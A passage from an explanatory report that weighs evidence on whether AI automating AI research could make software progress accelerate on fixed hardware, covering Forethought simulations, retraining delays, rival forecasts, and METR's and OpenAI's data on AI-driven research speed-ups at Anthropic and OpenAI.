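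This suggests that thinking can replace at least some experiments, which is evidence against a σ of zero. It matters for the loop because reducing the compute needed for inference lets a company do more thinking for each experiment. But any σ above zero would produce some gain from extra thinking when labour is scarce. To distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1, researchers would have to increase the thinking far enough to see whether the gains level off. The test also made one researcher think for longer, and adding more researchers may not help as much.

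*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) varied the hardware instead. It gave OpenAI's Codex agent eight research problems that needed graphics chips, first on Nvidia A6000 chips and then on eight much faster H100s, with three trials each and a matched budget. The faster chips did not consistently improve the results, and an automated reviewer's average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limiting factor.

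This agent would have gained more from better thinking than from better chips, because an agent that designs poor experiments can't make use of more compute. That doesn't contradict the objection, which concerns a time when good thinking is abundant and a million good agents might be short of compute. The scores are also unreliable, because the automated reviewers rated papers by AI agents more highly than human reviewers did.

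Like Ho and Whitfill, Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised experiment inside companies, but theirs would vary labour as well as experimental compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking about doubling would probably not reveal much about σ. With equal weights and λ = 1, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and no manager can judge that finely. Ten times as many researchers would multiply the pace by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6 for the same values of σ, a difference large enough to notice. Few managers have seen their staff grow tenfold while their compute stayed the same, but a company could create that situation with AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using agents in place of people in the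 randomised experiment.

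## How fast and how far could the loop run?

The value of r and the supply of experiments determine whether the loop speeds up. To forecast how much AI would improve in a year, we also need to know how fast the loop runs at first and how much further software can improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought combine all of these in one simulation. The simulation starts when a company has AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that compute stays constant from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

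The simulation draws four quantities at random from the ranges below, runs the loop forward, and repeats this many times.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the effect of more researchers on the pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

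Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better software. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a "year of progress" here means a tenfold increase. The ceiling is therefore 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first fully automated system. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero there.

### Where the ranges come from

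On Forethought's assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, gives a speed-up of about 15 times. AI researchers gave survey estimates of 10 when asked about the total gain, 28 when asked about separate sources of gain, and 21 when asked about the slowdown from having less compute. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation. They chose both the size of that reduction and the range around the median by judgement.

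The median r of 1.2 comes from the adjusted computer vision estimate, and the range runs from a third of that value to three times it. The range for p is a factor of two either way around assumed values for duplicated work and the weight of labour.

The ceiling has the least evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, which leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude, or two to six allowing for error. They then list reasons why software could learn more efficiently than a brain:

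| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain-sized system | 10–100,000 times |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3–10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 times |
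| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 times |

The largest factor comes from a scaling law under which a language model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, counting one per second. If the same law applied to brains, a system with far fewer connections and far more data could learn as much with about 30,000 times less computation. But brains may follow a quite different law.

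Multiplying all the factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain brings the total to 6 to 16. They acknowledge that this is much more than anyone has observed. The largest past gain they found was a reduction of two orders of magnitude, over three years, in the training needed to match GPT-2.

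This ceiling also limits how capable a model can become with fixed training compute, which is different from how little compute a model of fixed ability can need. No software could make a pocket calculator match a top human expert. A loop that only adds copies might reach its limit much sooner than one that also makes each copy smarter.

Progress could also stall well below any ultimate limit. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and that the available training data may not cover some skills. A company that automated its research with models like today's might reach one of these lower limits first.

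### One trajectory, step by step

The simulation updates the doubling time with a version of the formula for constant r:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

It uses p in place of λ because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in ability as an equivalent number of extra copies. An eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to 11.4 days. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so software alone would need eight doublings, rather than the usual four, to match a year of overall progress. At the median, the ceiling is then 88 doublings away, and each doubling lowers r by 1.2 ÷ 88, or 0.0136.

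For the first step, 1/1.2 − 1 is −0.167. Multiplying by 0.3 gives −0.05, and 2^(−0.05) is 0.966. The second doubling therefore takes 11.0 days, and r falls to 1.186. Repeating this gives:

| Doubling | r at its start | Length in days | Total days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 5th | 1.15 | 10.1 | 54 |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 16th | 0.995 | 8.6 | 153 |
| 20th | 0.94 | 8.7 | 187 |
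| 30th | 0.80 | 11.7 | 287 |
| 40th | 0.67 | 24 | 458 |
| 50th | 0.53 | 94 | 978 |

Each doubling takes less time than the last until r falls below one, just before the 16th doubling. After that, each takes longer. At the recent rate of AI progress, the 35.5 doublings in the first year would take 4.4 years, and the roughly 11 in the second year would take 1.4 years.

Nearly all of the first year's speed comes from the eightfold jump when full automation begins. The loop's own acceleration adds little, since the pace at its peak is only a third higher than at the start. If the doubling time had stayed at 11.4 days all year, software would still have doubled 32 times, giving four years of progress.

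The rule for r matters much more. If r stayed at 1.2 all the way to the ceiling, software would get there in ten and a half months, making 11 years of progress. Davidson and Houlden say their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or collapse while software is still far below it because further gains need experiments that the company doesn't have the resources to run.

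### What the simulation finds

The table gives the chance of compressing various amounts of AI progress into a short period.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The simulation compares progress from software alone with past progress from software and compute together, so matching three years of that past progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

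The 60% chance of a fast year is easy to confuse with the chance that r starts above one, which is also close to 60% in the simulation. They are separate outcomes. Using the update rule with the median p and ceiling, we can calculate how much progress the first year would bring for different starting values:

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
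| 8 times | 2.1 years | 4.4 years | 10.3 years |
| 32 times | 3.6 years | 6.7 years | 10.5 years |

With a 32-fold speed-up and an r of 0.8, the loop slows down from the start but still produces three years of progress in under seven months. In the second year, software doubles fewer than five times, only slightly faster than before automation. With a twofold speed-up and an r of 1.2, progress accelerates at first, but the year is unremarkable. With a twofold speed-up and an r of 2.4, almost eight years of progress happen in the second year, with little sign of this in the first.

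The simulation also assumes that full automation arrives suddenly. In a variant where AI's contribution grows over five years, Davidson and Houlden start with a median r of 1.7 and a ceiling three years further away, since software is less advanced when the variant begins. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They still describe the ten-year outcome as somewhat unlikely.

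### Training time

Improvements to how a model learns don't help the automated workforce until the company has trained a new model with them. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months. In the trajectory above, software doubles ten times in the first 100 days, so a company that began a 100-day training run on the first day would finish with a model that used none of the learning improvements made during the run. It could still apply some other improvements immediately, such as better prompts, lower numerical precision and better helper programs, but these might run out quickly.

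The company can ease this problem by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time on the same chips, instead of spending the same time training a better one. This works only if the company can divide the training among the chips well enough, since some steps of a training run depend on earlier ones.

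Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop. In a more extreme case, where the pace would otherwise double each time software doubles, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two, so it slows the fastest scenarios most.

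The retraining variant of the Davidson and Houlden simulation applies the same adjustment and gives probabilities within about two percentage points of the main results. The difference is small partly because the adjustment softens slowdowns as well as speedups, since the company can let its training runs grow longer again when progress slows.

A separate spreadsheet model in Forethought's retraining note gives a much longer delay. It assumes that training runs haven't shortened by the time full automation begins. The table shows how many months pass before the equations reach infinity.

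| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Part of the delay arises because, in the model with retraining, half the compute goes to training and only half to research. The rest comes from starting with long training runs. The small effect in the simulation is more plausible if automation arrives gradually, because companies then have time and reason to shorten their runs along the way. If it arrives suddenly, the first few months could be much slower than the simulation implies. In that case, Forethought thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless the gains that need no retraining are large.

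Training probably has some minimum duration, however much a company speeds it up. If each round of the loop improved software by the same proportion, according to Ord, progress would accelerate while rounds became shorter, settle into very fast exponential growth once they couldn't get any shorter, and level off as software neared its ceiling. If rounds couldn't get shorter than a week and each raised efficiency by 10%, the growth rate would peak at about 140-fold a year. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

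A shortage of training data might also slow the loop, for example if models need millions of recorded examples of every job. Forethought investigated whether such a shortage would be severe enough to stop progress accelerating and remained sceptical that it would.

### Slower and faster forecasts

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect far less from the software loop. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they accept that the loop might have about even odds of accelerating if research needed only thinking. But they expect research to need experiments too, and they doubt the loop would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

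They note that, of the software fields they considered, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though they concede that it can't show how easily thinking could replace experiments. They add that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment haven't dramatically accelerated science. That is weaker evidence, because people still had to do the work those tools didn't automate.

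The main disagreement is over how easily thinking can replace experiments, measured by the elasticity of substitution between them. The Davidson and Houlden simulation sets this elasticity to exactly one, which puts no ceiling on the pace of research. Erdil and Barnett use 0.7 as an example, a figure from American manufacturing. If thinking and experiments have equal weights, that value caps the pace at about five times its starting level, which would rule out the simulation's median speed-up of 8.

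An elasticity of 0.7 would also end acceleration early. If labour and experiments have equal weight when the loop begins, and the other parameters take Forethought's median values, progress stops accelerating once efficiency has slightly more than doubled. If r is instead at the top of Forethought's range, acceleration lasts until efficiency has risen about 70-fold, somewhat beyond Erdil and Barnett's limit. Their conclusion therefore depends on r as well as the elasticity, but holds for most of the plausible values of r.

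Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expect much faster progress. Their median estimate is that, with no increase in training compute, it would take about a year to get from an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to one that outperforms people at nearly everything. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate this with ten years of AI progress in 13 months, and their simulation gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

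Kokotajlo and Lifland reach this forecast differently, by estimating how long human researchers would need to build each stage of AI without AI assistance, then adjusting for how much AI speeds up the work. Their estimated speed-up is 5 times for a superhuman programmer and 417 times for a superhuman AI researcher, far above the simulation's maximum starting value of 32. With an elasticity of one and equal weights, reaching 417 by adding labour alone would take about 174,000 times as much of it. With an elasticity of 0.7, no amount of labour would be enough. The forecast therefore depends on AI researchers being much better than people at choosing experiments, so that they learn far more from each one.

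All three forecasts therefore depend on how much progress more and better thinking can get from a fixed supply of experiments. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a later model from the *AI 2027* forecasters, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model did, largely because it predicts smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. This delay concerns when the process would start, not how fast it would run afterwards.

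### When hardware can grow too

The discussion so far has assumed fixed hardware. If AI also helps design and build better chips, software and hardware improvements multiply each other, and the two feedback loops can accelerate together even if each would die out alone.

Suppose each doubling of cumulative research doubles software efficiency 0.6 times and computing power 0.5 times. Software efficiency then rises by a factor of 1.52 and computing power by a factor of 1.41. Either gain alone is too small to keep up with the growing difficulty of research, but the number of copies depends on their product, which rises by a factor of 2.14. The workforce therefore more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles, so progress accelerates. The combined r is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, since the returns add when the two gains are multiplied.

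Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use this rule to estimate that adding better chip designs to the software loop raises the chance of sustained acceleration from about 50% to about 75%, and that adding automated chip production raises it to about 90%. For chip technology, they start with an r of about 5, which counts all research inputs. They reduce it to 3 to count only human thinking, double it because better hardware also allows more capable models, and then lower it to about 4 because improvements get harder to find. Some experts think current chip designs are near fundamental limits, which would reduce r further. But if r for software were only 0.5, chip technology would need to add no more than another 0.5.

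*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth accelerates if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

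AI progress overall could therefore still accelerate if r is below one on fixed hardware, but the timing would depend more on the physical world. The rule for adding returns shows whether growth eventually accelerates, but not how long each part of the loop takes. A company can change the programs around its models in seconds, while Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades.

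Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that the returns in different loops are also likely to rise and fall together. If additional intelligence contributes little to research because physical tests or other inputs limit progress, r will be lower for both software and chips. If more computing power doesn't produce much more intelligence, both hardware loops weaken. This correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than if each loop's returns were independent.

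## Is the loop already running inside AI companies?

AI companies are adding chips, staff and AI agents at the same time, so faster progress at any of them could have several causes. It would be evidence of the software loop only if it came from more research labour by AI, and if that labour grew because each copy needed less compute, not because the company bought chips or took them from other projects.

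The loop is already running in a weak form if a company's agents have ever found an efficiency improvement that let the company run more agents. But a loop can run without sustaining itself. Whether progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

### A test of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one scale. They multiply three factors:

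strength = return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

The product measures how much further gain one efficiency gain produces through the loop. Suppose training efficiency rises by one log point, or about 2.7-fold. This raises the index by 6.5 points. Each point makes research somewhat more productive, and the additional research effort raises efficiency again. If this second gain is larger than one log point, progress accelerates without more chips or staff.

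| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research inputs each tripling every year |
| Research gain per index point | Unknown, roughly 0.09 | Staff estimates of their own productivity |
| Index points per log point of efficiency | 6.5 | Index scores compared with training compute |

With the first and third factors set to 1 and 6.5, the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more index point must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate that Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

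The estimate of the actual gain covers a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087). The loop's strength is then 0.56, a little over half of what it needs to sustain itself.

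The research gain per point is by far the weakest of the three factors, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR gave little weight to a similar staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

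Research depends on experiments as well as labour, so even a true fourfold gain for engineers would less than quadruple research effort. If labour has half the weight in research, four times the labour doubles the effort. The gain per point then falls to about 4%, and the loop's strength falls to 0.28.

But 9% is also an average over a period in which AI improved a lot. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 index points and again over the last four, the latest gain would be 0.17 log points per index point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

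They also suggest a way to estimate the gain without surveys. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on inference shows how much an additional unit of AI labour contributes. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one index point is equivalent to 0.15 to 0.3 log points of extra inference compute. Multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives the research gain per point. At 0.3 log points, inference would have to make up 51% of research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even 100% would fall just short. No company publishes the share, and the trade-off may have changed since 2023.

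The other two factors are better measured but still doubtful. The value of 6.5 comes from the effect of training compute on the index, so it assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The retraining experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails when hardware is fixed, because many algorithms help only at larger scale. The return to research is assumed to be exactly 1, but published values vary widely.

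The test also measures something broader than the number of copies. In the test, better algorithms produce more capable models, which do better research. If a company used a saving only to run more copies of the same model, the index wouldn't change, so the formula wouldn't include the gain.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

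METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that alternative choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The mix of tasks may also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics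 at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index is the better guide to AI research, but it could show a speed-up that other abilities don't share.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR notes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and researchers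 at both organisations are unsure how to read it.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private report that METR read gave a central estimate just under two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

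The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

But a loop too weak to sustain itself could still double the pace of software progress. If growth in staff and chips alone would produce steady gains in efficiency, a loop with a strength of 0.56 would make each gain lead to another 56% as large, then another 56% as large as that, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 times the original gain. Software progress would eventually run at more than twice its former pace and stay there as long as the company kept adding staff and chips, but it would slow if the company stopped.

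### Other explanations for the speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have made the same one-time gain that OpenAI made a year earlier. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast, while Anthropic's continued at their old rate. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Each company seems to have sped up once, and its scores then rose in a roughly straight line, though the data are limited.

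METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 fits this account of the start of the acceleration, so the disagreement is about 2026. A straight line on this kind of index represents steady exponential growth. A one-time change in training methods would make the line steeper once, while a growing contribution from AI would keep bending it upwards. A year of scores from a few models is too little data to distinguish the two shapes.

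Model size may also explain part of the speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and finds that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, the lasting speed-up is smaller than 1.9. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out.

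Compute for experiments is probably the most important alternative for judging the loop. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is only part of what a company spends on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. Using a model from Greenblatt, he assumes that software progress is proportional to

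labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% gives AI a 44% share of the speed-up, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The same formula shows how much AI would have to contribute if compute for experiments did not speed up. Making software progress 1.9 times as fast takes 3.2 times the labour. But if half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from training compute, and that half continued at its old rate, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. That takes 6.5 times the labour, which is more than even the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported. Some of the acceleration therefore probably came from more compute for experiments or from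 an unusually productive new method.

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute partly from the company's incentives, so the share he attributes to AI is also an estimate. The extra compute might also be an indirect effect of AI, since better agents make more experiments worth running. Even so, that compute would not be available on fixed hardware.

### Tasks, code and experiments

Companies have published more about what their agents do than about how much the agents speed up research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

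A second measure is how well models choose what to try next. In comparisons that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This measure is closer to the judgement that research requires, although choosing one step well is easier than running a whole project.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but, as Udinmwen reported, failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which means writing code that runs trained models.

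That failure rate matters more for the loop than the 46%, because better inference code is one of the most direct ways to reduce the compute each copy needs. The agents do worst at this work, but they may still help people who do it, since the measure counts only tasks the agents finish on their own.

Success rates are also weak evidence of the overall pace of research. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may now pick the ones they expect agents to complete. Even if agents did 46% of all research work without taking any human time, people would still have to do the other 54%. The staff could then work at most 1.85 times as fast, and the speedup would be smaller if they had to wait for experiments.

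OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says its available compute had also grown significantly, which could explain much of the rise. Agents had taken over a good deal of technical support, and some teams got fewer requests for help from colleagues. High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote.

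A company can use AI heavily without speeding up its progress. If its agents did just enough extra research to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, progress would stay steady, as Jones's model predicts, but it would slow without the agents.

### The hundredfold shift in compute

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months, as reported in July 2026. This is the most striking figure for the growth of an automated workforce, but the increase came mainly from a decision about how to use chips. We can show how little of the growth software savings could explain by combining this figure with earlier estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadruples each year and that the pooled efficiency gain is 0.92 log points a year.

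| Source of growth over six months | Factor | Log points | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger share of research compute | 100 | 4.61 | 80% |
| More chips | 2 | 0.69 | 12% |
| Less compute per copy | 1.6 | 0.46 | 8% |
| All three | 317 | 5.76 | 100% |

The calculation assumes that research compute grew as fast as OpenAI's total compute and that each copy's work stayed the same. But agents took on harder tasks and probably used more compute for each, so the number of researcher-equivalents grew much less than 317-fold. Either way, efficiency would account for a small part of the growth.

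Agent working time gives a similar result. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August they worked 3.1 times as many hours as the people, an increase of at least 1.13 log points in about two and a half months. At the pooled rate, efficiency would have contributed 0.19 log points in that time, no more than about a sixth of the increase. Spending also kept rising, and by OpenAI's November report the median researcher there was using $2,400 of inference a day at list prices, four times the August figure.

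A company can make this shift only once. If the share is already 20% of research compute, it can grow at most fivefold, and if it is 50%, it can only double. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual share, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the shift is still to come.

Compute can move quickly between uses. In August, OpenAI's new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the compute allocated to them in certain training workloads fell by 59.2% in a week. Teams offset about 85% of the decline by allocating more compute to other models. OpenAI therefore had plenty of other work waiting for those chips, so giving chips to agents probably delays someone else's experiments.

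The hundredfold figure could still be a sign that the loop is getting stronger. Under the spending-based method, if a company spends a larger share of its research budget on inference, this implies that AI labour has become more useful, and the research gain per index point rises in proportion to that share. But even with the most favourable estimate of what an index point is worth, inference would have to take up 51% of research spending to reach the threshold. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, that is 77% of research compute.

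Rapid growth in inference also lowers the return to research, the first factor in the test, unless software progress speeds up to match. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because inference probably still accounts for a small share of spending. If that share were 5% and inference kept growing 100-fold every six months, total research effort would grow by 1.50 log points a year instead of 1.10. If efficiency still tripled each year, the return would fall from 1 to 0.73.

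### How far is the loop from sustaining itself?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive results from AI show sharply diminishing returns, and that steady progress already takes exponentially more resources. Researchers may therefore need better AI just to maintain the present pace. Naam still expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies.

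Naam's range implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he uses. Much of the difference could come from how much one discounts the fourfold productivity gain. In their formula, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means that AI multiplied total research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 index points. That range is a reasonable reading of the evidence from before the autumn of 2026. If labour has a weight of one third, even a true fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6.

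Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens that argument because METR found a speed-up that was hard to see without data on unreleased models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data.

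Tom Davidson of Forethought answers the broader objection by splitting the loop into three stages. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to raise total research effort, and that effort has to produce still more capable AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously thought, but the second only slightly stronger, because a shortage of experiments could still appear later. For the third, he argues that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up still has to explain it, and if research effort didn't grow much, the same effort must have produced more progress than expected.

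This reply works only if nothing else grew. Tadepalli also points to more compute for experiments, which raises research effort without making any stage stronger. A new training method would count in favour of the third stage, as Davidson says of reinforcement learning, but it might speed up progress only until the method is exhausted.

Davidson also argues that if extra labour has doubled the pace, the strictest views on compute bottlenecks are ruled out. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour alone could more than double the pace. But if labour and research compute both doubled, the pace would double whatever the elasticity was. The evidence therefore counts against a severe bottleneck only to the extent that compute for experiments stayed near its earlier trend. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner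 than before, but has moved only moderately towards expecting acceleration once it arrives.

### The missing data

AI companies could settle much of this with figures they probably already have. The table is based mostly on the list of requests by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Missing data | What is public | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Inference's share of research spending, by year | No level for any company | Separating reallocation from efficiency, and estimating the gain per index point |
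| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Uncertain outside estimates | Measuring efficiency growth inside companies |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Mostly total headcount | Measuring the growth of human effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Estimates without a series over time | Measuring the growth of all research effort together |
| Research output under randomly assigned resources | Nothing | Measuring what AI, people and compute each contribute |

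To measure a loop that works only through the number of copies, companies would also need to report how much compute their agents use on a fixed set of research tasks. A fall in that figure would show how much of the AI workforce's growth came from copies needing less compute. The rest would come from changes in the total number of chips and the share of compute used for inference.

Randomised trials could measure the weakest factor directly. A company could give some teams a new model a few weeks before the others and compare their progress. If the models were one index point apart, the trial would have to detect a 15% difference. If the output of similar teams typically varies by half a log point, the usual statistical rule of thumb requires about 170 teams in each group, more than a company is likely to have. If the models were five points apart, the trial would have to detect a 2.2-fold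 difference, and seven teams in each group would be enough. The trial would have to measure useful improvements, because counting lines of code or experiments would mostly measure how active the agents were.

Varying experimental compute in the same trial would show whether the gain depends on giving teams more chips. Some teams would get the better model with their usual compute, some would get extra compute with the old model, and some would get both. If only the teams with both sped up much, Tadepalli's explanation of the acceleration at Anthropic would look right, and the gain would largely disappear on fixed hardware.

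Confidentiality is a larger obstacle than measurement. Anthropic showed METR its training compute in each domain, scores for unreleased models and its own analyses of the speed-up, but withheld most of the important details from publication. OpenAI announced a hundredfold increase without giving the starting share, perhaps because growth rates reveal less to competitors than levels do. With that share, outsiders could calculate how much further the reallocation can go.
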